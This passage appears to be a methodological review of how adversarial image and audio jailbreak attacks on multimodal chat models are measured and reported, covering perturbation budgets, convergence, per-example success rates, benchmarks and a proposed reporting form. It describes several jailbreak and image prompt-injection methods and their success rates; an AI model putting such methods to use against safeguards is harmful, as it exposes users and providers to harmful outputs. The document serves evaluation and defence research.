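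An attack's success rate without a defence matters just as much. Jia and colleagues also tested two defences on LLaVA-1.5, where CS-DJ never succeeded even without a defence, so neither defence could have lowered its success rate. In the paper's table, MML's success rate rose from 0.67% to 1.13% after safety training with VLGuard, though the text gives the rise as 0.93% to 1.73%. Jia and colleagues suggest that safety training may create new weaknesses. The table's percentages fit a test of 1,500 requests, which makes the rise a difference of seven successes. The 95% margin of error for the rise is about 0.7 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

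### Settings and convergence

Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's settings can change its success rate by orders of magnitude. A paper should therefore report every setting and explain how the team chose it. For a gradient attack, these include the number of steps, step size, loss and starting points.

The team should also show that the search has converged, meaning that more steps no longer help. The simplest test is to double the number of steps and check that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. For classifiers at a perturbation budget of 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Query-based attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and researchers have sometimes needed a million gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

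A flat loss curve doesn't prove that the attack found the image with the highest loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, and the loss tended to level off too low with all of them. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice epsilon and checks progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on every model in that comparison.

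The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Across 43 classifiers, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most consistent version of ordinary gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss. Under Auto-PGD, it was 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with a new one.

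Cross-entropy can fail when a classifier is extremely confident, because its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single label. Croce and Hein's loss prevents it by dividing one gap between scores by another:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here *z_y* is the score of the correct label, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

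Many image jailbreaks also use cross-entropy, calculated on a target text. A team could try a second loss to see whether the first is limiting the attack. It should also plot the loss and the judged success rate on requests not used in the search, both against the number of steps. The loss may keep falling after the success rate has peaked, as Bailey and colleagues suspected when their images without a perturbation limit did worse than those with one.

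### The worst attack for each example

Suppose a team tries two attacks on three requests:

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 3 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Success rate | 67% | 33% | 100% |

The average over both attacks is 50%, and the better attack succeeds 67% of the time. But an attacker who can use either method succeeds on every request, so the model withstood nothing in this test. Carlini and colleagues want papers to report this last figure, the per-example success rate. If *s* is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on example *x* and 0 otherwise, then

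$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a}s_a(x)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}s_a(x)$$

The left side uses the best attack for each example, while the right side uses one attack for all of them. Per-example reporting also prevents the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B.

For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues find that the success rate of the best single attack is often close to the share of inputs on which at least one attack works. The gap could be larger for jailbreaks because the methods differ so much. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Jia and colleagues report success rates of 50.67% for MML, 32.00% for CS-DJ and 30.60% for HIMRD, which splits the harmful request between the picture and the text. At least one of these attacks could work on anywhere from 50.67% to 100% of requests, depending on how much their successes overlap.

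When a chat model is tested with several attacks, each one adds another chance of a lucky reply or a judge's error, so the baseline should get as many attempts as all the attacks combined.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, object that worst-case rates hide partial progress. For example, a defence that removed 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every picture would still score 0%, the same as no defence, because an attack needs only one. They propose also measuring how hard it is to find a successful perturbation in a randomly chosen part of the permitted set. In their experiments, most defences that strong attacks had broken didn't reduce the number of dangerous perturbations at all. That supports the usual practice of treating such defences as failures, though it doesn't answer the objection in principle.

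How much the objection matters depends on the attacker. A gradient search may easily find the 1% of successful changes that remain. But if an attacker makes random changes and 5% of them work, removing 99% of the successful ones would raise the expected number of attempts from 20 to 2,000. That could be a real obstacle for someone whose account may be blocked.

### Rules that need adapting

One test shows whether an adversarial image fools an ordinary classifier. For a chat model, researchers have to estimate the probability of success from sampled replies and an imperfect judge, and the gradient search usually optimizes for something other than that success. Several checklist items compare two success rates that should come in a certain order. With a classifier, the wrong order probably means the attack is faulty, but with a chat model the cause could also be chance, the judge or a poorly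 chosen target text.

The checklist's advice on randomised defences applies to almost any chat model, even one without a defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend first switching the randomness off to check that the attack works at all, then restoring it and computing the attack over many random draws. For a chat model, that means testing at temperature 0 first, then at the temperature people use.

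The curve of attack success against perturbation budget is still useful, but it needs error bars and may fall in places, for the reasons given earlier. Finding the smallest successful budget for each picture also becomes harder. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search, which tries the middle of the range and then continues in the upper or lower half. If a picture at 8/255 produces a harmful reply half the time, testing only one reply would send the search up or down at random. The team has to define success first, perhaps as at least 10 harmful replies out of 20.

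A chat model may refuse a harmful request at any budget, so testing whether an unlimited attack reaches 100% success requires a goal that no safeguard blocks, such as having the model repeat a harmless sentence exactly. Bailey and colleagues' unlimited attack always produced its chosen sentence. The search could evidently control the model's output, so the weaker jailbreak result probably came from the target text. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying any new attack on a model known to be vulnerable, which works equally well for chat models.

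Carlini and colleagues compare white-box and black-box attacks on each example as well as on average, and the white-box attack should never do worse. When a classifier fails this test, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless but successful perturbations still exist. For chat models, the comparison only makes sense if both attackers may submit the same inputs. A black-box attack that uses a picture of written instructions can beat a white-box perturbation limited to 8/255 even when nothing is wrong, because the white-box attacker wasn't allowed to submit such a picture.

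If a white-box attack with no perturbation limit still fails, the search missed an image that would have worked. Gradient masking is one possible reason, but the search may also have optimized for the wrong target text. Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger text jailbreaks than automated searches do. A white-box success rate is therefore a weaker guide to the worst case for a chat model than for a classifier, and a paper should count the best attack on each request, whether a person or an automated search found it.

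OmniSafeBench-MM doesn't allow this check. Jia and colleagues report their white-box attacks on an old model, MiniGPT-4, and their black-box attacks on ten others.

Carlini and colleagues use transfer attacks to detect gradient masking, because perturbations often transfer between classifiers. Image jailbreaks rarely transferred in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a defence works. The best surrogate is probably the same model without the defence, which Carlini and colleagues also recommend for classifiers.

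Some other items need only brief comments:

| Item on the checklist | Use with chat models |
|---|---|
| Compare with the corrected results of earlier defences | No change. If a later attack cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the figure to use is 80%. |
| Release the code and the model | No change where possible. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. For a commercial model, give the version and the test dates, since companies may update it without notice. |
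| Don't test only with the attack used in training | Also avoid a judge that resembles the defence's own filter. Both may miss the same harmful replies, which makes the defence look nearly perfect. |
| Try random noise of the same size | The suggested 10,000 or more tries per example may cost too much when a judge has to read every reply. A smaller number still gives a baseline. |
| Test general defences with rotations and common distortions | For speech, use changes of speed, pitch and volume. |
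| Prove a lower limit on robustness where possible | Existing proofs show that a label stays the same within epsilon, and "harmless reply" has no equally exact definition. |

### Why a shared epsilon needs a new reason

Croce and colleagues use limits from earlier research that are small enough for the correct label to stay the same, but that reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks. If a limit is meant to keep the change unnoticed, it should come from tests with viewers or listeners. A limit of 8/255 on photographs of 32 × 32 pixels is little help in predicting what people would notice in a screenshot of 896 × 896 pixels, and no help for a recording. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify any norm limit. Citing earlier papers justifies a limit only as a way to make results comparable, which is a good reason if other teams use the same limit and measure it in the same way.

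### How RobustBench made results comparable

RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, shows how much a team has to set besides epsilon. The attacker always has the model's weights. For the small CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, the perturbation limit is 8/255 under the L-infinity norm or 0.5 under L2, and each norm has its own ranking. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the limit is 4/255 under L-infinity, and every model is tested on the same 5,000 images. Models may take images of different sizes, which Croce and colleagues treat as part of each model's design.

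The attack is the same for everyone too. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four methods and leaves the user no settings to tune:

| Part of AutoAttack | Method | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Raises the loss within epsilon | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | Pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label | Nine target labels, 100 steps each |
| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest successful perturbation | Nine target labels, 100 steps each |
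| Square Attack | Uses queries and no gradients | One run of 5,000 queries |

Each method attacks only the images on which the previous ones failed, so the final score reflects the worst case for each image. Using different kinds of attack also reduces the risk that a quirk of one defence stops every attack.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried to follow the 2019 checklist. This is good evidence that a standard test is useful in addition to a good checklist, because teams that follow the checklist still tune the attack on their own defence.

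AutoAttack, the standard attack, can fail as well. One paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had succeeded on many images the gradient attacks missed. When they ran it from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks have finished. RobustBench also has a column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, so better attacks can correct the AutoAttack score.

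RobustBench excludes some defences to keep its results reliable. It doesn't accept classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that give random answers, or that run a search before answering. Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works well on such models, and acknowledge that leaving them out could discourage useful research. A chat model that samples its replies would break the rule on randomness, and an attacker wouldn't have access to the weights of a commercial one.

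### Newer benchmarks for images and audio

OmniSafeBench-MM, by Jia and colleagues, standardises the requests, 13 attacks, 15 defences and the rule for judging replies. The judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 10, and relevance to the request and level of detail from 1 to 5. A reply counts as a success only if it scores at least 3 on all three scales. A team that uses this rule can compare its results with the others in the benchmark, but not with those in older papers that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

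The perturbation budget gets much less attention. The main text mentions a "feasible perturbation set" but gives no norm or epsilon, and the attack details are in an appendix. Jia and colleagues compare their benchmark with five earlier ones by the number of risk categories, prompt types, models, attacks, defences and measures, but not by perturbation budget or number of attempts.

These are the results of the five white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4:

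| Attack | What it changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JPS | Picture and text | 62.93% |
| Visual-Adv (from Qi and colleagues) | An existing picture | 47.87% |
| UMK | Picture and text | 37.07% |
| DeltaJP | An existing picture | 24.47% |
| ImgJP | A picture of random noise | 15.40% |

This table is more useful than five separate papers because the attacks share the same requests and judge. But JPS also controls the text, so its lead over Visual-Adv may come from that rather than from a better way of changing images. A RobustBench-style ranking would put these attacks in separate lists and give every attack in a list the same limit.

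For audio, AJailBench (Song and colleagues) states a budget as a transcript threshold, but this doesn't provide a common limit for the kind of noise WhisperInject adds. Unlike RobustBench, therefore, neither benchmark offers a standard attack together with a published norm and epsilon for all entries. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) still listed standardised evaluation as future work.

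### Is the problem too vague to measure?

Rando and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes deeper than missing standards, because adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models. (Carlini is an author of both their paper and the checklist.) "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers leave the decision to another model, which attackers may also be able to fool. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user just supplied would produce harmful text but reveal no interesting weakness. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on a classifier trivial.

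They don't accept newer models' better scores as proof of progress either. These models may be harder to attack on average, but a determined attacker can still get harmful replies from most of them.

Part of this argument is weaker for images and audio. Rando and colleagues write about text jailbreaks, and one of their main complaints is that gradient searches work badly on text, which isn't true of pixels. The problems with defining harm and judging replies are the same for every kind of input.

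One reply, which Rando and colleagues discuss themselves, is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented artificial limits for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but mostly chose to study attackers without them. Rando and colleagues accept that this has value when a paper demonstrates a real danger. Such a paper needs a convincing example but not an exact measure of harm. For papers that aim at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm-bounded one, because researchers can measure progress on those. They also argue that a field that can't solve the narrow problems has little hope of solving the broad one.

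Image attacks suit a benchmark with fixed conditions and a clear test of success. The benchmark could fix a few open models, a set of photographs and a perturbation limit of 8/255, measured on the saved file. It could run the models at temperature 0 and count an attack as successful only if the model writes a chosen sentence exactly. Nobody would have to judge harm, and a standard set of attacks could test every defence in the same way. Some prompt injections are nearly as easy to score, since researchers can check whether the model sent the email the attacker asked for.

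A defence might do well on this benchmark and still allow jailbreaks. Success at a given perturbation limit also depends on the attacker's goal, as it did for Bailey and colleagues, so a benchmark would need several goals and a separate score for each. Image classifiers could likewise be robust to norm-bounded perturbations and still be vulnerable to real attackers. Rando and colleagues still describe norm-bounded robustness as largely unsolved after a decade of work, but everyone can at least see that it is unsolved because the teams working on it measure the same thing.

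## What does a complete attack report look like?

The table below uses the same form for seven attack papers from 2025 and 2026, four on images and three on audio, to find out what they leave out. The sample is small and hand-picked to include different kinds of limits, so it can reveal gaps but can't show how common they are in the field.

Two of the image papers are new here. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) alters a photograph to make a model write toxic text. It penalises large changes during the search instead of setting an epsilon. *JPS* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines one altered picture with a block of text that goes before every harmful request. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues behind AudioJailbreak.) CrossMPI is Yang and colleagues' uneven-budget attack.

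"Not stated" means that the paper omits the item and has no appendix or link to code. "Not in paper" means that the item is missing from the main text and appendix but may be in the released code. A dash leaves open whether the paper or its code gives the item.

| Attack | Reference input | Norm and epsilon, with scale | Visibility or audibility evidence | Access | Target queries | Optimisation steps | Responses per request | Rule for success |
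|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaiLIP | A clean photograph | No epsilon; penalty on mean squared error, pixels 0–1, final error not stated | SSIM and LPIPS for BLIP-2 only | Weights, implied by the use of gradients | None needed with the weights | 5,000 | Not stated | Toxicity classifiers; threshold not stated |
| JPS | An "original image"; which one is not in paper | L-infinity 32/255; scale not in paper | Not in paper | Weights; attacker also writes text | Every training request once per round, for five rounds | About 20 per image stage | Not in paper | Each benchmark's own judge, plus a judge of usefulness |
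| CrossMPI | Photographs from three datasets | L-infinity limit averaging 16/255, pixels 0–1 | Five similarity scores | Weights of surrogates; knows the user's question | None claimed | Not in paper | Not in paper | Model follows the attacker's task; judge not in paper |
| VisInject | Seven photographs and screenshots | L-infinity 16/255, pixels 0–1 | PSNR 25.2 dB | Weights of two to four surrogates, which are also the targets | None claimed | 2,000 | One for each of 15 questions | Three separate rules |
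| AudioJailbreak | Spoken request; none for an added sound | L-infinity 1 or 0.02, samples −1 to 1; none for an added sound | 30 listeners judged intent, not noise | Controls the whole request, or only a sound after it | – | – | Ten trials in a loudspeaker test | Reply begins with a fixed sentence |
| WhisperInject | Usually a voice asking about the weather | L-infinity 0.2 to 0.5, samples −1 to 1 | STOI; six listeners recognised the sentence | Weights | None needed with the weights | – | – | StrongREJECT or LlamaGuard |
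| AJailBench | Spoken jailbreak requests | No norm; transcript similarity of at least 0.638 | Three students rated intelligibility | – | – | Up to ten rounds of edits | – | No refusal phrase; policy violations separately |

### Gaps that prevent comparison

The image papers most often omit the number of responses per request, which is missing from JaiLIP, JPS and CrossMPI. The JPS success rates on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench are multiples of 0.5%, which fits one verdict per request. But each verdict could be on a single response or on the best of several, and the paper doesn't give the temperature either. Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 62.93% for JPS on MiniGPT-4, far below the 98.00% that Chen and colleagues report on HarmBench. The two tests used different requests and judges, but without the number of responses we can't tell how much of the difference they explain.

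JaiLIP also leaves out the number of test prompts. As a baseline, Mia and Amini ran an attack on MiniGPT-4 modelled on that of Qi and colleagues, with the same number of steps. At 64/255, a classifier flagged 54.2% of the responses as toxic, while Qi and colleagues had reported 67.2%. JaiLIP's own attack reached 66.4%, which is no improvement on that older figure. If both tests used 1,225 prompts, the 13-point gap between the two baselines is too large to be chance, and something in the set-up must differ. If the newer test used only 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points, and chance could explain much of the gap.

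An unclear rule for success is at least as serious. In VisInject, Liu and Lao applied three rules to the same 6,615 comparisons. The success rate is 66.4% if any clear change in the response counts, 0.756% if the response must contain something related to the attacker's phrase, and 0.030% if it must contain more or less the phrase itself. CrossMPI counts cases where the model follows the attacker's task but doesn't explain who or what decided this, so a reader can't tell which of the three rules it resembles.

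JPS has a second measure, the share of responses that would actually help an attacker. The paper defines it once as a share of all requests and once as a share of the successful responses only, but the results fit only the first definition. When the researchers sent the 200 HarmBench requests to the open model InternVL2 as plain text, 12 responses counted as harmful, and the second measure was 6.5%. That is 13 out of 200, and no whole number of responses out of 12 gives 6.5%. The second judge must therefore have passed at least one response that the first had rejected.

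The way a team chooses its surrogate can matter as much as the attack. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 66.36% over six target models and three datasets, using whichever surrogate worked best on each target. Like Qi and colleagues' choice of budgets, this requires feedback from the target, which the stated attacker doesn't have. The appendix contains the full results, from which one can calculate the average for each surrogate on all the other models. It is 68.9% for the version of MiniGPT-4 based on Llama 2, 56.4% for the version based on Vicuna, 31.4% for InstructBLIP and 14.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The first figure exceeds 66.36% because it leaves out the Llama 2 version as a target, and that version is one of the hardest to attack from another model.)

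### Gaps that matter less, or only for some claims

None of the four image papers tested visibility on a group of people. Their success rates can still be compared, but the lack of testing undermines claims that nobody would notice the change. Mia and Amini call their JaiLIP images imperceptible, but on BLIP-2 these score 0.474 on SSIM and 0.628 on LPIPS. Their baseline at 16/255 does better on both, with a higher SSIM of 0.598 and a lower LPIPS of 0.478. The baseline at 32/255 has almost the same LPIPS as JaiLIP, 0.660.

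On MiniGPT-4, the paper gives no image-quality scores, and JaiLIP's penalty can hardly have limited the change. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = \text{MSE} + c\,L_{\text{model}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in the pixels and *L* with the subscript "model" is low when the model is likely to write the toxic target sentences. Moving every colour value by 64/255 adds only 0.063 to the MSE. For MiniGPT-4, *c* was 1, so a fall of 0.063 in the model's loss would make up for this very visible change. For BLIP-2, *c* was 0.01, and the loss would have to fall by 6.3. The attack on MiniGPT-4 was therefore probably close to unconstrained. Stating the final MSE for each model would have settled the matter in one line.

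A report on an attack that combines text with an altered picture should give the success rate for the text alone, because stating an epsilon doesn't help much if the picture isn't what makes the attack work. On MiniGPT-4, the JPS text succeeded on 96.5% of the HarmBench requests without the altered picture and 98.0% with it, a difference of three requests. On InternVL2, the success rate was 18.5% without the picture and 93.5% with it. The 32/255 limit on the picture is therefore important for interpreting the InternVL2 result but nearly irrelevant to the MiniGPT-4 one.

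The form should also include the target's full name. The caption of one appendix table in the JPS paper names GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, as the target. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the table's totals are identical to those for MiniGPT-4 in the main results, and the surrounding text also refers to MiniGPT-4. Someone who saw only that table would think an attack that needs the model's weights had succeeded 92% of the time on a model whose weights are secret.

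Leaving out details of the search usually weakens a paper's efficiency claims more than its reported success rate. Chen and colleagues contrast the roughly 20 gradient steps in their attack, JPS, with the thousands that earlier attacks needed. But JPS has six image stages, one at the start and one in each of five rounds. In every round, the target model also answers all the training requests, and a separate model with 14 billion parameters grades the answers and rewrites the text. JPS may still need less total computation than earlier attacks, but the step count alone doesn't show this.

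### BLIP-2 at 93% and at 0%

Yang and colleagues tested CrossMPI on BLIP-2, and Liu and Lao tested VisInject on the same model, both under a nominal L-infinity limit of 16/255. When Yang and colleagues applied the same limit to every pixel, images made using MiniGPT-4 succeeded on BLIP-2 93.24% of the time. VisInject's images never measurably changed BLIP-2's responses, even though Liu and Lao had used BLIP-2 to make them.

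Changes of about 16/255 can control BLIP-2, so VisInject's 0% doesn't show that the model is immune to changes of that size. BLIP-2 compresses the whole picture into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, and Liu and Lao suggest that such a bottleneck may provide substantial robustness against limited perturbations without any extra training. A successful attack on BLIP-2 is good evidence against this, even if the two experiments differ in other ways.

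Some caution is warranted because the CrossMPI paper doesn't specify which version of BLIP-2 was attacked, though all versions have the bottleneck. Its published procedure also doesn't guarantee that every change stayed within the limit. But in the paper's test of different budgets, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on every target even at a nominal limit of 8/255, so any excess would have to be large to change the conclusion.

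The comparison does not show that CrossMPI is the stronger attack, let alone by 93 percentage points. Its attacker knows the user's exact question and makes a new perturbation for each photograph. In one dataset, the user always asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the attacker wants the model to answer as if asked to name the animal in a picture of a sheep. VisInject's attacker uses the same noise on all seven images and faces 15 different questions. The photographs, target answers and rules for success also differ.

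To find out which attack is stronger, researchers would have to run both on the same photographs, with the same questions, target phrase and judge. They would also have to decide whether the attacker knows the question in advance, because CrossMPI depends on that knowledge and might do much worse without it.

### Two model statements

A paper can describe the main conditions of an attack in about 80 words. All names, dates and numbers in the two examples below are invented.

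For an image attack:

> The attacker has the weights of model M 2.1 and controls the image but not the user's question. We attacked 200 photographs under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, with pixels scaled to 0–1, measured on the saved 448 × 448 PNG. For each photograph, we ran three restarts of 1,000 gradient steps and kept the image with the lowest loss. The model answered one unseen question per image at temperature 0. It wrote our target sentence exactly for 61% of the altered photographs and 0% of the originals. We did not test whether people could see the alterations.

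For an audio attack:

> The attacker can only query speech model S, which we tested on 3 May 2026. We added noise to recordings of 150 spoken harmful requests, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB overall and at least 6 dB in every 50-millisecond window. We did not run a listening test. For each request, we sent 40 versions with random noise as files and sampled one response to each at temperature 1. Two people read every response. At least one response was harmful for 46% of requests, compared with 12% when we sent the clean recording 40 times.

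Both statements say that nobody tested whether people notice the change. That is acceptable as long as the title and abstract don't call the attack imperceptible. In the audio statement, the baseline also gets the same 40 tries as the attack.

### The minimum and the extras

Most of the information in these statements is already in a team's code and notes. Other items need new experiments, and it would be unreasonable to expect every paper to include them all.

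| Topic | Every paper can state | Needs extra experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Reference input, norm, limit, scale, where in the processing the limit applies, largest change in the final files | Success at several limits and from several reference inputs |
| Visibility or audibility | Whether anyone tested it, and how | Blind viewing or listening tests under realistic conditions |
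| Access | What the attacker has, knows and controls; any earlier contact with the target | Tests on a target that played no part in development |
| Search | Steps, restarts, surrogates, and how the team chose the final input | Longer runs to check convergence; a comparison at equal compute |
| Responses | Number of requests, inputs per request and responses per input; temperature | A curve of success within *k* attempts |
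| Success | The exact rule, the judge and its version, the number of successes and the total | A check of the judge against people |
| Baseline | Success with the unmodified input and the same number of attempts | Success with each part of the attack removed |

The baseline is the only item in the minimum column that may require new runs. Liu and Lao collected a response to the clean image for every question, and Mia and Amini also tested clean pictures. On Mia and Amini's 150 questions about transport, the judge counted 46.67% of MiniGPT-4's responses as jailbroken with the clean picture and 84.67% with the altered one. The attack raised the rate by 38 points, and reporting only the second figure would have made its effect look more than twice as large.

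Beyond the basics, what a report includes should depend on what the paper claims. For example, it should include a comparison at equal compute if the paper claims that its attack needs little computation, but can leave this out if the paper claims only that the attack is possible.

### Filling in the form without thinking

Carlini and colleagues warn against blindly following the checklist they wrote. Similarly, a team can fill in every box on a reporting form and still run a poor experiment.

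VisInject has an entry in every column of the table, but important problems remain. Liu and Lao say they checked their automatic judge against "a human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. The two agreed fairly well, but two models can share the same mistakes. All 15 test questions also came from the 60 used to make the pictures. This hardly matters with so few successes, but a high success rate would not have shown that the attack works with unseen questions.

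A form is still useful because specific numbers make mistakes easier to find. Yang and colleagues state that they tested 500 images per dataset, but they report a success rate of 28.43%, which is impossible with 500 images and fits 29 successes out of 102. They also report one competing attack's average as 40.73% in a table and 54.57% in the text. Without the number of images or the full table, readers could not have noticed either problem.

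Journals and conferences can reduce box-ticking by letting authors write "does not apply" with a reason. JaiLIP, for example, has no epsilon, and giving the final error is better than inventing an epsilon to complete the form. Reviewers also shouldn't score papers by the number of completed boxes. Checking whether the stated conditions support the main claim is more useful.

### Do detailed reports help attackers?

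The appendix of the JPS paper includes the complete text of a working attack and the finished picture, but not the temperature or the number of responses per request. These missing details would have helped readers interpret the results, and omitting them protected no one, since the material that is easiest to misuse was published.

Nearly all the conditions in the form describe an attack without reproducing it:

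| Part of the attack | What a paper can state | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Altered picture or recording | Limit, measured change, resolution or length, file format | The file |
| Text that goes with it | Length, who or what wrote it, success without it | The wording |
| Harmful requests | Number, source, broad categories | Dangerous details |
| Responses | Judge, rule for success, verdict for each request | The harmful text |
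| Search | Steps, restarts, queries, total compute | Code and tuned settings |

A report can state that a perturbation stayed within 8/255 and took 1,000 steps without revealing the perturbation itself. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string calculated from its contents. If the team later shares the file with a provider or another research group, the recipient can use the hash to confirm that it is the one from the paper.

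Publishing the attack conditions carries some risk. Attackers who read that a commercial model fails within 40 queries learn which model to try and roughly how many queries they will need. If the provider hasn't fixed the weakness, it makes sense to tell them first and delay the paper. But the success rate in the abstract already reveals much of this, so the risk is mainly a reason to publish later, rather than to leave out details.

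Holding back files also prevents other researchers from checking the result directly. Liu and Lao released their pictures, responses and code, partly because their main finding is that the attack rarely delivers the chosen phrase. They argue that others couldn't verify this criticism of the field without the data, and that an attacker would do better with simpler methods, such as writing instructions in the picture. Their argument seems reasonable for faint noise that rarely works on small open models, but it would be weaker for a picture that reliably jailbreaks a widely used commercial product.

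They also published the judge's stored verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the paper's figures without paying to run the judge again. Teams that withhold their images can still release a list of anonymous request numbers and verdicts. Readers could then check the averages and margins of error, or calculate how often at least one of several attacks worked. Checking whether the verdicts were right would still require access to the responses, which the team could give to a few trusted reviewers.
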